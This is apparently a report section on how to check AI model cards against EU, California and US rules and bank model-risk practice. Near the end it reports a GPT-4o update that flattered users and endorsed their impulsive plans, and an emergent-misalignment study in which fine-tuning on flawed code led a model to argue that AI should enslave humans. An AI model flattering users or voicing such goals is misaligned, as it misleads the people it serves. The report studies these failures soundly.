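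Interviews with developers suggest why some risks are reported less than others. One interviewee said of bias that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". Another said that companies avoid reporting environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. Harmful content gets more attention because it can embarrass a company's customers. A missing result may therefore mean that a developer found the subject commercially or politically awkward, so readers shouldn't assume the risk is low.

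Developers and outsiders can each test things that the other can't. A developer can test a model before release, switch off its safeguards and search the training data for leaked test questions. It also knows how much energy the training used and who labelled the data. An outside tester has less reason to hide a bad result but often gets only the finished product, after release. Outsiders also concentrate on popular models from the United States and China, so a buyer of a less popular model may find no outside tests.

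### Making results easier to check

After consulting 23 experts, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard with a three-page template. They designed it for benchmarks of chemical and biological dangers but think it would be easy to extend to other subjects. Under STREAM, developers report most of the details in the table above, along with what result would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability and whether they set that threshold before the test. They also report how long staff had to study the results before release and whether staff disagreed about them. A reader could then see whether a developer had changed its threshold after a bad result or had given staff only a day to interpret hundreds of tests.

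Publishing some of these details could help people misuse a model. In such cases, STREAM recommends giving the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including a statement from that body in the card. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could follow it fully even if the test itself was badly designed.

Shared tests would make results more comparable. François and colleagues suggest a closed evaluation server for child-safety classifiers. A trusted organisation would keep a set of verified images, run each developer's model on them and return the results by group in a standard format. The developer would never see the images, which are illegal to possess in most countries. The same arrangement could protect other tests from leaks. The organisation would have to limit how often each developer could submit a model, since a developer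 with unlimited attempts could keep adjusting its model until the score rose.

One objection is that publishing a classifier's weaknesses helps offenders evade it. François and colleagues reply that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that platforms should use several layers of protection so that getting past one isn't enough to avoid detection. This reply is convincing for broad results such as detection rates by age, because platforms need them to decide where to add protection, but less convincing for the exact image changes that fool a classifier.

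More outside testing would also help. Reuel and colleagues recommend giving testers access rights and steady funding, and creating "safe harbours" to protect developers from legal penalties for disclosing results in good faith. This protection might encourage companies to publish unfavourable results, but it would have to be narrow so that they couldn't use disclosure to avoid responsibility for harm they should have prevented.

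Even a careful outside tester may not be able to prove which model produced the results. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that a developer can change a model without changing its name. Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, proposes three steps:

1. The developer publishes a hash of each released version. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.
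2. The tests in the card run inside secure hardware, which makes a complete record that nobody can edit and links it to the hash.
3. The developer deposits a copy of the model with a third party, who reveals it under conditions set in advance, such as when public models have become at least as capable in every risky area. Anyone can then check the hash and repeat the tests.

Before the model becomes public, the developer could prove cryptographically, without revealing the weights, that the model produced a particular answer.

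The hash would need to cover the system prompt and filters as well as the weights, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share weights but have different safeguards. A developer could also record ten test runs and publish only the best one. To prevent this, it could publish a list of planned tests beforehand, so that readers would notice a missing result.

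## Checking a card against the law and common practice

The EU, California and the US federal government all require some documentation for foundation models. Developers must give much of it to regulators or customers but don't have to publish it, so a gap in a public card doesn't always mean that a developer has broken the law.

| Rule | For the public | For regulators | For customers |
|---|---|---|---|
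| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Summary of training content | Technical documentation, on request | Documentation for downstream developers |
| California's SB 53 | A report with each new frontier model; from the largest developers, also a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Serious incidents; risks from the company's own use of its models | Nothing separate |
| US federal memo M-26-04 | Nothing | Nothing | Documents for agencies that buy language models |

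### What the EU requires

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of that part of the AI Act as of July 2026, lists four duties for providers of general-purpose models. Providers must write technical documentation, including test results, and give it to regulators on request. They must also give other documentation to downstream developers, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish the summary of training content. Only the summary has to be public, so a provider could comply with Article 53 without publishing a model card, a test result or a list of uses.

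Fairly small models can fall under these rules. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a guideline of 10²³ training operations for models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with 10 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, so such a model would probably count.

Developers can show that they comply with the law by following a voluntary code, the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025). It comes with the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which marks who should receive each answer. Downstream developers should get the answers marked for them without asking.

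| Subject | What downstream developers receive | What regulators can request |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion weights | The same range; for the EU's AI Office, a figure to two significant digits |
| Uses | Intended or restricted uses, the usage policy, and suitable or unsuitable kinds of product | The same |
| Training data | Types, sources and cleaning methods | Also the amount, how the developer obtained it, and checks for illegal content and bias |
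| Training process | Nothing | The main steps and the reasons for them |
| Computing power and energy | Nothing | Estimates of both |
| Proof of which model it is | Nothing | A hash or web address, where available |

Some of these choices are odd. A downstream developer needs the hash as much as a regulator does, to check that the model it downloaded is the one described. The entry on uses lets the model's developer describe either intended or restricted uses, so a reader may learn about only one kind.

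The form's biggest gap is that it has no field for test results. The European Commission's *Annex XII*, which sets the legal minimum for downstream developers, doesn't mention them either. The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) does require evaluation results for models with systemic risk, but that documentation goes to regulators.

Downstream developers can still ask for results. Article 53 entitles them to information that gives them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Companies that follow the code promise to answer requests for necessary extra information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. Someone building a tool to summarise clinic letters could ask for error rates on long medical documents. But the model's developer can withhold trade secrets, and the code doesn't oblige it to run a new test if it has no such results.

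*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that have signed it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta isn't on the list. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Signing doesn't prove much by itself, because the European Union states in the code that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

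### The open-source exemption

Developers of open-source models don't have to prepare the documentation for regulators and downstream developers. To qualify, they must use a licence that lets people access, use, change and share the model, and they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public training summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

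The AI Act doesn't require a public card for a small open model. There is a good argument for this, since anyone can download the model and test it. But testing won't reveal what the developer rewarded in training or which failures it noticed and didn't fix, and a public card may be the only place where a downstream developer can find this out.

### How the EU enforces the rules

Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, access models for its own tests, impose fines and order companies to fix problems, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

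The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the European Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that hadn't published a training summary. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for failing to reply.

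Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. The AI Office now expects developers to have their documentation ready.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a confidential channel for reporting model developers that break the rules. A small downstream company can use it to complain if a model developer ignores its request for documentation.

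None of this guarantees that the documentation is accurate. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter in which three civil society groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market.

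### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. When they release a new model of this size, or substantially change an existing one, they must publish its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, along with a way to contact them. They can put this in a model card or system card.

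Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must summarise their assessments of these risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They can leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

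Developers report other information only to the state. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The largest developers must also send it summaries of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The law defines a catastrophe narrowly, as roughly an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. A developer can therefore comply without testing for toxicity, ordinary factual errors or political slant.

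The size threshold also leaves out some large models. Training a model with a trillion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the limit. A developer that trained only models of this size wouldn't have to publish anything under SB 53, however capable the models were.

A published framework gives outsiders something to compare the card with. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, arguing that the company hadn't applied safeguards its own framework called for. OpenAI disagreed with that reading of the framework. The complaint would have had little basis without the framework and the system card.

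### Selling to the US government

In December 2025 the White House budget office issued memo M-26-04, which carries out a presidential order against "woke AI". It required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and to update their purchasing procedures by 11 March 2026.

Agencies must request at least four things from a seller: an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way for users to report problems. They can ask for more, including details of training and the results of bias tests. The seller must give these documents to the agency but doesn't have to publish them.

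A seller could provide all four documents without testing the model for political slant. An agency that cares about slant should therefore ask for results on paired prompts, broken down by topic and produced with the system prompt its own staff will use. The agency is well placed to insist because it can decline to buy the model.

### What published cards contain

The main problem used to be missing cards. Liang and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face in 2022. Fewer than half of the models on the site had a card, though those models accounted for about 90% of downloads. Developers usually filled in the section on training, but fewer than a fifth of the cards had anything in the sections on limitations or evaluation.

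The study of 500 models found that nearly all the most popular models on Hugging Face now have a card, so the content matters more than whether a card exists. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 cards from the site. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing needs and performance measures. About 65% mentioned safety tests and about 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses, often without much detail.

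Inconsistent section names also make the cards hard to compare. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different names, including 97 for information about usage and 52 for evaluation. A card with no "intended use" section may still give that information under "applications" or "how to use", so it is worth checking for those before concluding that the developer left it out.

Mamirov and colleagues then had three language models score the public documentation of 50 AI models, with a majority vote deciding whether each topic had detailed information, a mention or nothing. Each model could earn four points each for information on deceptive behaviour, hallucinations and child safety, or 200 points per topic across all 50 models. The models lost 148 points on deceptive behaviour, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety. Scoring all 50 cost less than $3, so anyone could repeat it every month.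 But the exact scores deserve some caution, since the paper gives the number of subsections in its scheme as 23 but lists 36.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assesses companies on much more than their model cards. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering topics such as the sources of training data, the model and its tests, and how people use it after release. The researchers asked each company for a report on its main model. When a company didn't submit one, they gathered public information with help from an AI agent, whose findings they checked by hand.

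The average score in the Index was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM got 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and what effects that use has. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much the overlap raised the models' test scores. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, got no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

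The 17-point fall in the average exaggerates the change. The researchers revised the indicators for the first time and made several of them harder to satisfy. They also added four companies that did badly (xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba). The average for the nine companies they scored in both years fell by 6 points, from about 55 to about 49.

Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score halved and Mistral's fell by more than two-thirds. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so a low score can partly reflect a refusal to take part.

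Releasing the weights doesn't guarantee good documentation. Among companies with open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did best. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest American developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one, which would explain why they scored in the middle.

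xAI scored 14% in the Index and around 80% in the Atlas by Mamirov and colleagues. The Index scored Grok 3 and gave about a third of its points for information about data, computing power and other resources used in development. The Atlas gave 45% of its points for information on safety tests and serious risks, and its review of recent documentation included the card for Grok 4.1. A company can publish a fairly complete safety card while revealing almost nothing about its data, so the scores for the topics buyers care about are more useful to them than the totals.

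The Index is also getting old. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced it on 9 December 2025, and there seems to be no 2026 edition yet. The models it covers, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, have successors with their own documentation.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) is more recent but narrower. It uses more than 150 documents to track what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models after release. The leading companies made significant progress in 2025–2026 on sharing how people use their models. The rest made less progress, which the report rates as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another. Developers report child sexual abuse material, but the public still can't find out how common other kinds of misuse are. Most cards come out on the day of release, so they can't contain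 this information unless developers update them.

### Late, thin and missing cards

Some of the largest developers have released models without a card. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short card about three weeks later. Outside experts criticised the card for giving few safety details. Google said the first release was experimental, which was a weak reason because the public could already use the model. The same delay could now break California's law if the model were above the size threshold.

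OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. That argument is reasonable for catastrophic risks, which a less capable model is unlikely to increase, but downstream developers still need to know how often GPT-4.1 invents facts or produces abusive text.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card for it in August. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said soon after the release that xAI had tested the model for dangerous abilities. But people who used it in those first weeks couldn't see the results.

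There are also more ordinary causes. Mamirov and colleagues point out that good documentation takes staff time, and that engineers, safety researchers and communications staff each have part of the information. Companies in a hurry to release a model may leave the card until last.

The timing of publication suggests that the threat of fines helped persuade more developers to publish the training summaries that EU law requires, although many of these summaries are vague. In *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, the online magazine Tech Policy Press reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI hadn't published any. Once the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, AIAL found that many more developers had published them, and OpenAI told reporters that it was doing so, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026).

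### Do cards change what people do?

In an experiment, Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a sparse card or none, then tracked weekly downloads. Downloads rose moderately after the new cards appeared.

This seems to conflict with the study of 500 models, in which downloads were almost unrelated to how much a card covered. But nearly all of those models already had a card. Adding a useful description where there was none may attract users, while adding a section on risks to an existing card may not. If so, developers have a commercial reason to write a basic card but little reason to make it thorough.

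Downloads are a poor measure of whether people make better decisions, though, because a good card should sometimes lead people to reject a model. If a developer reports that a model misses one medicine in ten, a clinic that reads this and chooses another model has used the card well, but the download count goes down.

Boyd (2021) gave engineers a training dataset with ethical problems and gave some of them a datasheet as well. Those with the datasheet were more likely to notice the problems when they first looked at the data. The study involved only 23 people, and a datasheet describes data rather than a model, but the result shows that documentation can influence someone who has it open while working.

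Crisan and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people, including analysts with no training in machine learning as well as experts, as they used different versions of a model card. Standard cards were written mainly for experts, and the analysts needed more guidance to understand them. Interactive cards, which let readers try the model on their own examples, helped. A downstream developer with no machine learning specialist may therefore learn more from ten sample answers than from a page of benchmark scores.

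The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make a broader case against compulsory disclosure in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). Disclosure works only if lawmakers ask for the right information, companies explain it clearly, and readers find it, understand it and use it well. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that this process usually fails, most often because people face far more disclosures than they could ever read. Lawmakers keep adding more anyway, because disclosure costs governments little and hardly anyone opposes it.

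Chae and colleagues reply that readers of model cards are more technical than readers of consumer notices. This is a good reply for some readers. A bank's risk manager, for example, is paid to read the documentation and can ask the developer questions. But professionals also run out of time, and many small companies choose a model without any specialist staff.

Disclosure can work even if few people read it, because companies may fix a problbefore they have to report it. Los Angeles began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998, and an influential study found that hygiene improved and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. A later reanalysis found no clear effect on illness. No comparable study of model cards exists, so nobody knows how often a developer has delayed or improved a model because a bad result would have appeared in its card.

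### A short checking procedure

Anyone can check a card in an hour or two by reading it with one use in mind:

1. List what is missing. Write down what the use requires, such as results in a certain language, and search the card under several possible headings. Then look in the usage policy, the EU training summary and the cards for earlier versions. If the information isn't there, ask the developer and record the date and the answer.
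2. Mark every claim that has no test behind it. Words such as "robust", "safe" and "state-of-the-art" need a number, a description of the test and a model version. Without them, treat the claim as untested, even if it is plausible.
3. Cross out comparisons between results that came from different questions, settings or graders. If a comparison matters to the decision, run both models on the same examples.

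A company choosing a model to summarise clinic letters, some of them in Polish, might record these problems:

| What the card contains | Problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A list of 40 supported languages, with results only in English | Polish results are missing | Ask the developer for them, and test 300 Polish letters if it has none |
| "Highly reliable on medical documents" | No test supports this | Ignore the claim and measure errors on real letters |
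| "3% errors, compared with 6% for a competitor" | The competitor's figure comes from its own card, which used longer letters | Give both models the same letters and the same grader |
| "Refuses 99% of harmful requests" | The card doesn't give the system prompt | Repeat the test with the company's own instructions |

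## Using a card in model risk management

Banks used models to price loans, detect fraud and estimate losses long before foundation models existed. Since 2011, US regulators have published broad guidance on managing the risks, a process called model risk management. This process can help any organisation decide how far to trust a model, and a model card can supply some of the information it requires.

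### The US guidance for banks

In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026). They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They define model risk in terms of financial harm, so an organisation outside banking would need to add harm to people's health, safety or rights to that definition.

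Suppose a bank has a model that predicts which borrowers will fail to repay. The model's inherent risk comes from its design and data, and rises with its complexity and number of assumptions. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output, so a model that helps set the terms of $5 billion in loans has more exposure than one that covers $50 million. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. Models used to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risks generally count as riskier.

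A model's materiality depends on both its exposure and its purpose. If the bank used the same model only to decide who gets a brochure about budgeting, its inherent risk would stay the same but its materiality would be low. The bank might then just keep the model on a list and watch for changes that could make it more important. Even an accurate model can be risky if people misuse it, for example by applying a home loan model to small businesses.

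The agencies also advise banks to assess the combined risk of models that share data, assumptions or methods. This matters for foundation models because a bank might build a dozen tools on one model, and a bad update to that model could affect every tool.

SR 26-2 also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing to get it changed. An analyst too junior to delay a launch over a serious fault doesn't meet this standard, nor does a senior manager whose bonus depends on the launch.

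Validation has three parts. To check conceptual soundness, the bank examines whether the model's design, assumptions and data suit its intended use. In outcomes analysis, the bank compares the model's output with what actually happened. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default, about 50 should have defaulted. In ongoing monitoring, the bank checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

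SR 26-2 isn't enforceable. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for not following it, though they can act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". They leave the choice of controls for such systems to each bank's risk management. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) said in its notice about the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of these systems.

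### What fills the gap

The OCC, which supervises national banks, published a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026. Its title is "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI of every kind, and it is also known as Bulletin 2026-54. The OCC groups sixteen components into six pillars. An examiner could apply them to a tool that summarises customers' complaints like this:

| Pillar | Question about the complaints tool |
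|---|---|
| Purpose | What may the tool do, and which records may it read? |
| Risk | What happens if it leaves out a report of fraud? |
| Control | What prevents it from doing something it isn't allowed to do? |
| Oversight | Who watches its performance and is accountable for its mistakes? |
| Resilience | How would staff handle complaints if it failed? |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work? |

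The OCC suggests that banks can classify uses by their possible consequences, the degree of human oversight and the system's authority to act, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

The OCC's framework for bank examiners sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC doesn't expect them to use it to assess their own AI, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) notes that banks typically follow such guidance closely. This makes sense because examiners are likely to ask the questions it contains.

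The Conference of State Bank Supervisors published a similar guide for state examiners in September 2026. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the guide contains questions, documents and risk tiers, and that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Unlike SR 26-2, the guide covers generative AI, according to *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026).

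The UK's written guidance has no such gap. The Bank of England's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* slides (2025) explain that its 2023 principles, SS1/23, apply to all types of model. Deputy governors Breeden and Woods wrote to the Chancellor in April 2026 that most participants in the Bank's AI roundtables didn't yet see a need for detailed AI-specific rules.

Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, will apply a new version of its *Guideline E-23* to banks and insurers from 1 May 2027. The law firm Deeth Williams Wall explains that the previous version covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, while the new one covers any model that "processes input data to generate results". That definition would include a language model that summarises complaints.

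The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted in November 2025 on AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions. Under the draft, which covers generative AI and AI agents, institutions would be expected to keep an inventory of their AI and assess how much each use matters.

### From the card to daily use

Suppose a bank wants to use a foundation model to summarise 8,000 complaints a month so that staff can send each one to the right team. The model's card helps at every step, but the bank has to find out a lot for itself.

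| Step | Card fields that help | What the bank must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Developer, exact version, licence, upstream models | Which products contain the model, who is responsible for each, what data they can read |
| Risk tier | Known failures, foreseeable misuse | Whom an error would harm, how badly, and whether staff could undo it |
| Validation plan | Test results and settings, languages, untested uses | Error rates on its own complaints with its own instructions |
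| Approved uses | Intended, unsuitable and prohibited uses | What staff want to do with the model, and which laws apply |
| Controls | Safeguards, and test results with and without them | Whether reviewers notice errors, and who can switch the tool off |
| Monitoring | Test dates, training cut-off, changes from the last version | Whether errors are increasing and whether the model has changed |

The inventory should have a separate entry for each use, with the exact model version and a saved copy of the card, so that the bank still knows what it relied on if the developer edits the online card. Some uses are easy to miss because the bank never chose the model. For example, a summary button in its complaints software may run on another company's foundation model, and the bank will have to ask the software company which one.

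A bank can't take the risk tier from the model card, because the tier depends on how the bank uses the model. It might rate the same model as low risk for writing a staff newsletter, medium for summarising complaints and high for refunding customers up to $200 without approval. The risk also depends on volume. If the model summarises 8,000 complaints a month and one in twenty mentions fraud, it will handle 400 fraud complaints, and overlooking 2% of them means missing eight a month.

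The bank should start planning its validation with what the card leaves out. Perhaps the developer tested summaries of news articles in English, while the complaints are full of spelling mistakes and some are in Spanish. Nobody can fully trace how billions of weights produce a summary, so the bank can't check conceptual soundness as it would for a simple formula. The Federal Reserve accepts that comparing some models with others may be more practical. The bank could run a second language model and a basic keyword search on the same complaints. If the keyword search finds the fraud reports just as reliably, the bank may not need a foundation model for that task.

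Outcomes analysis is also harder for summaries than for loans, because no later event shows whether a summary was right. Experienced staff can read each complaint and list the facts a summary must include before they see the model's version. The bank can also check which team resolved the complaint. If the staff find serious errors in 16 of 800 summaries, the serious error rate is 2%.

The bank should approve only uses that the developer allows and that the bank's own tests cover. If staff later start using the summaries to decide how much compensation to offer, that is a new use and needs its own analysis, even if the software hasn't changed. Deciding compensation requires different information from choosing a team.

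Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes two forms of human oversight in the framework. With a "human in the loop", someone approves each output before anyone uses it. With a "human on the loop", someone watches the system and can step in. Neither helps much if the person doesn't notice mistakes. The bank could test its reviewers by mixing 50 summaries with known errors among correct ones. At an error rate of 2%, the model would produce 160 bad summaries a month. If the reviewers caught only 30 of the 50 in the test, a miss rate of 40%, they would let about 64 of those 160 through.

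Monitoring needs a large enough sample to detect a change. If staff check 200 summaries a month, they should find about four errors at the usual 2% rate. Suppose the bank investigates whenever they find eight or more. If the error rate doubled to 4%, a month's sample would trigger an investigation only about 55% of the time. By checking 800 summaries and investigating at 24 or more errors, the bank would detect the doubling in about 94% of months, with a false alarm in about 4% of normal months. A bank that can't do this many checks could concentrate on complaints about fraud, where a mistake matters most.

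### When the buyer can't look inside

Banks buy many of their models, and the seller may keep the code, training data and methods secret. The agencies acknowledge this in SR 26-2 but still advise banks to validate bought models, or pay someone else to do it, and to check regularly that the models are still accurate and fit for purpose. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, mostly because other companies had developed the models.

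The bank should treat the card as evidence to challenge. For each claim that matters to its decision, it can ask who measured the result, whether the test resembled its own use and whether it can reproduce the figure. Suppose the card for the complaints model reports errors in 0.5% of news summaries. The bank's own figure of 2% has a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 3%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The card could still be accurate. Complaints may be harder to summarise than news articles, the bank's instructions may be worse, or its staff may be stricter than the developer's grader. The bank could run news articles through its own set-up to help find out which explanation is right.

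The developer has to answer some questions itself, such as how long it keeps customers' data and how much notice it gives before changing a model. Its answers belong in a contract, because a developer can usually edit a card whenever it likes. But vendors may not be ready to put them in one. Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025) warns that many AI vendors may not yet have the governance, validation and reporting that the Canadian guideline requires.

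It is wasteful for hundreds of banks to run the same tests on the same model, and small banks may not have anyone who can run them. Banks could share the general tests, such as those for toxicity or invented facts. But each bank would still have to test the model with its own documents, instructions and staff, which other banks' results don't cover.

### How banks check general-purpose models

Banks rarely publish their validation reports, so most public information comes from supervisors and industry groups. MAS reviewed a selection of banks in mid-2024 and found that they mostly used generative AI to assist staff rather than to deal directly with customers. The banks tested models for the uses they intended, required human oversight and added filters. Some also did "compensatory testing" on AI from other companies, running extra tests to make up for what they couldn't find out from the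 supplier. The review is more than two years old, and banks have since moved on to AI agents, but testing each use separately is still sensible.

Industry groups have tried to standardise the work. FS-ISAC is a group that shares security information among financial companies. Its *Generative AI Vendor Evaluation & Qualitative Risk Assessment* directs a bank to one of three levels of vendor checks, depending on the intended use and how much risk the bank is willing to take. A much longer framework from February 2026 has 230 control objectives on subjects such as validation, monitoring and vendors. More than 100 financial institutions helped develop it, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

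US examiners already ask about much of this. The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) cites three unnamed sources who said federal supervisors were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening. The supervisors also asked about human oversight, "kill switches", vendors' subcontractors and plans for leaving a vendor after a security breach.

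A bank can have the right committees and still test its models poorly. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that most institutions have an AI committee, a list of approved tools and a ban on others, but that these structures can confirm decisions instead of challenging them. It points out that Enron also had a risk committee. A good way to check is to ask when the validators last delayed or rejected a model. If they never have, either every proposal deserved prompt approval or the bank has no effective challenge.

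### Why cards go out of date

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI had published GPT-4o's system card in August 2024 and had since made several major updates under the same name, so by April 2025 the card described a noticeably different model from the one in ChatGPT.

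OpenAI's explanation also shows how a fault can get through testing. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened other rewards that had limited flattery. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the model anyway. A downstream developer that relied on OpenAI's standard tests would have missed the problem too.

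Downstream developers can often avoid surprise updates by choosing a dated version of a model, which the provider promises not to change. This keeps the weights the same, but the provider could still tighten a filter around the model overnight, and a fraud team might find that the model now refuses to discuss scams. Providers also eventually retire old versions, so developers will still have to test a replacement later.

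Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can change behaviour unrelated to those examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On eight selected questions that had nothing to do with programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for example arguing that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The fine-tuned model still refused most openly harmful requests, so a test of refusals alone would have missed much of the change.

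A bank is unlikely to train a model on sabotaged code, but fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less safe. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on an ordinary instruction dataset raised its rate of harmful responses from about 5% to over 30%. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may hold up better. But a bank that fine-tunes a model on past customer complaints can't assume that the refusal rates in the original card still apply.

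Someone can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it or compress it to run on cheaper computers, and upload the modified copy under a new name with hardly any documentation. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced family trees among nearly two million models on Hugging Face. They found that cards tended to get shorter from one generation to the next and relied more on templates and automatically generated text. A bank that finds such a copy should look for the original model's card, but treat that card's test results as background until it has tested the copy.

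### When to test again

The bank can detect unannounced changes by running a fixed set of complaints through the model every week and comparing each result with the original one. Suppose the model originally made errors on 10 of 500 complaints. One week it makes 22, getting 14 complaints wrong that it used to get right and 2 right that it used to get wrong. If nothing had changed, new errors and new corrections should be about equally common. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time, so the bank should ask the provider what changed. The bank should expect an occasional false alarm from weekly tests. It should also keep the complaints private so that they don't end up in training data.

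Other changes are known in advance. OSFI expects Canadian institutions to set their own criteria for when a self-learning model, which keeps adjusting to new data, has materially changed. For a foundation model, the bank could decide in advance which changes require which tests:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model version, fine-tuning or compression | The full validation, including refusals and questions outside the intended task |
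| A new system prompt or filter | Harmful and harmless requests, and a sample of normal work |
| A new tool, database or search function | Accuracy, use of sources, and attempts to make the system exceed its permissions |
| A new language, group of customers or type of document | Error rates for the new cases |
| A new purpose, many more users or less human review | The risk tier first, then any tests the new tier requires |
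| A correction to the card | Any decision that relied on the corrected entry |
| A serious error or a credible outside report of one | The same request and similar ones |

A provider may retire a version before the bank has finished testing the next one. In SR 26-2, the agencies suggest that a bank that urgently needs a model it hasn't validated should warn users about the model's limitations, and could restrict what they use it for or monitor it more closely. The complaints team, for example, could read every fraud complaint in full until the tests are finished.

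## Deciding whether a model fits a purpose

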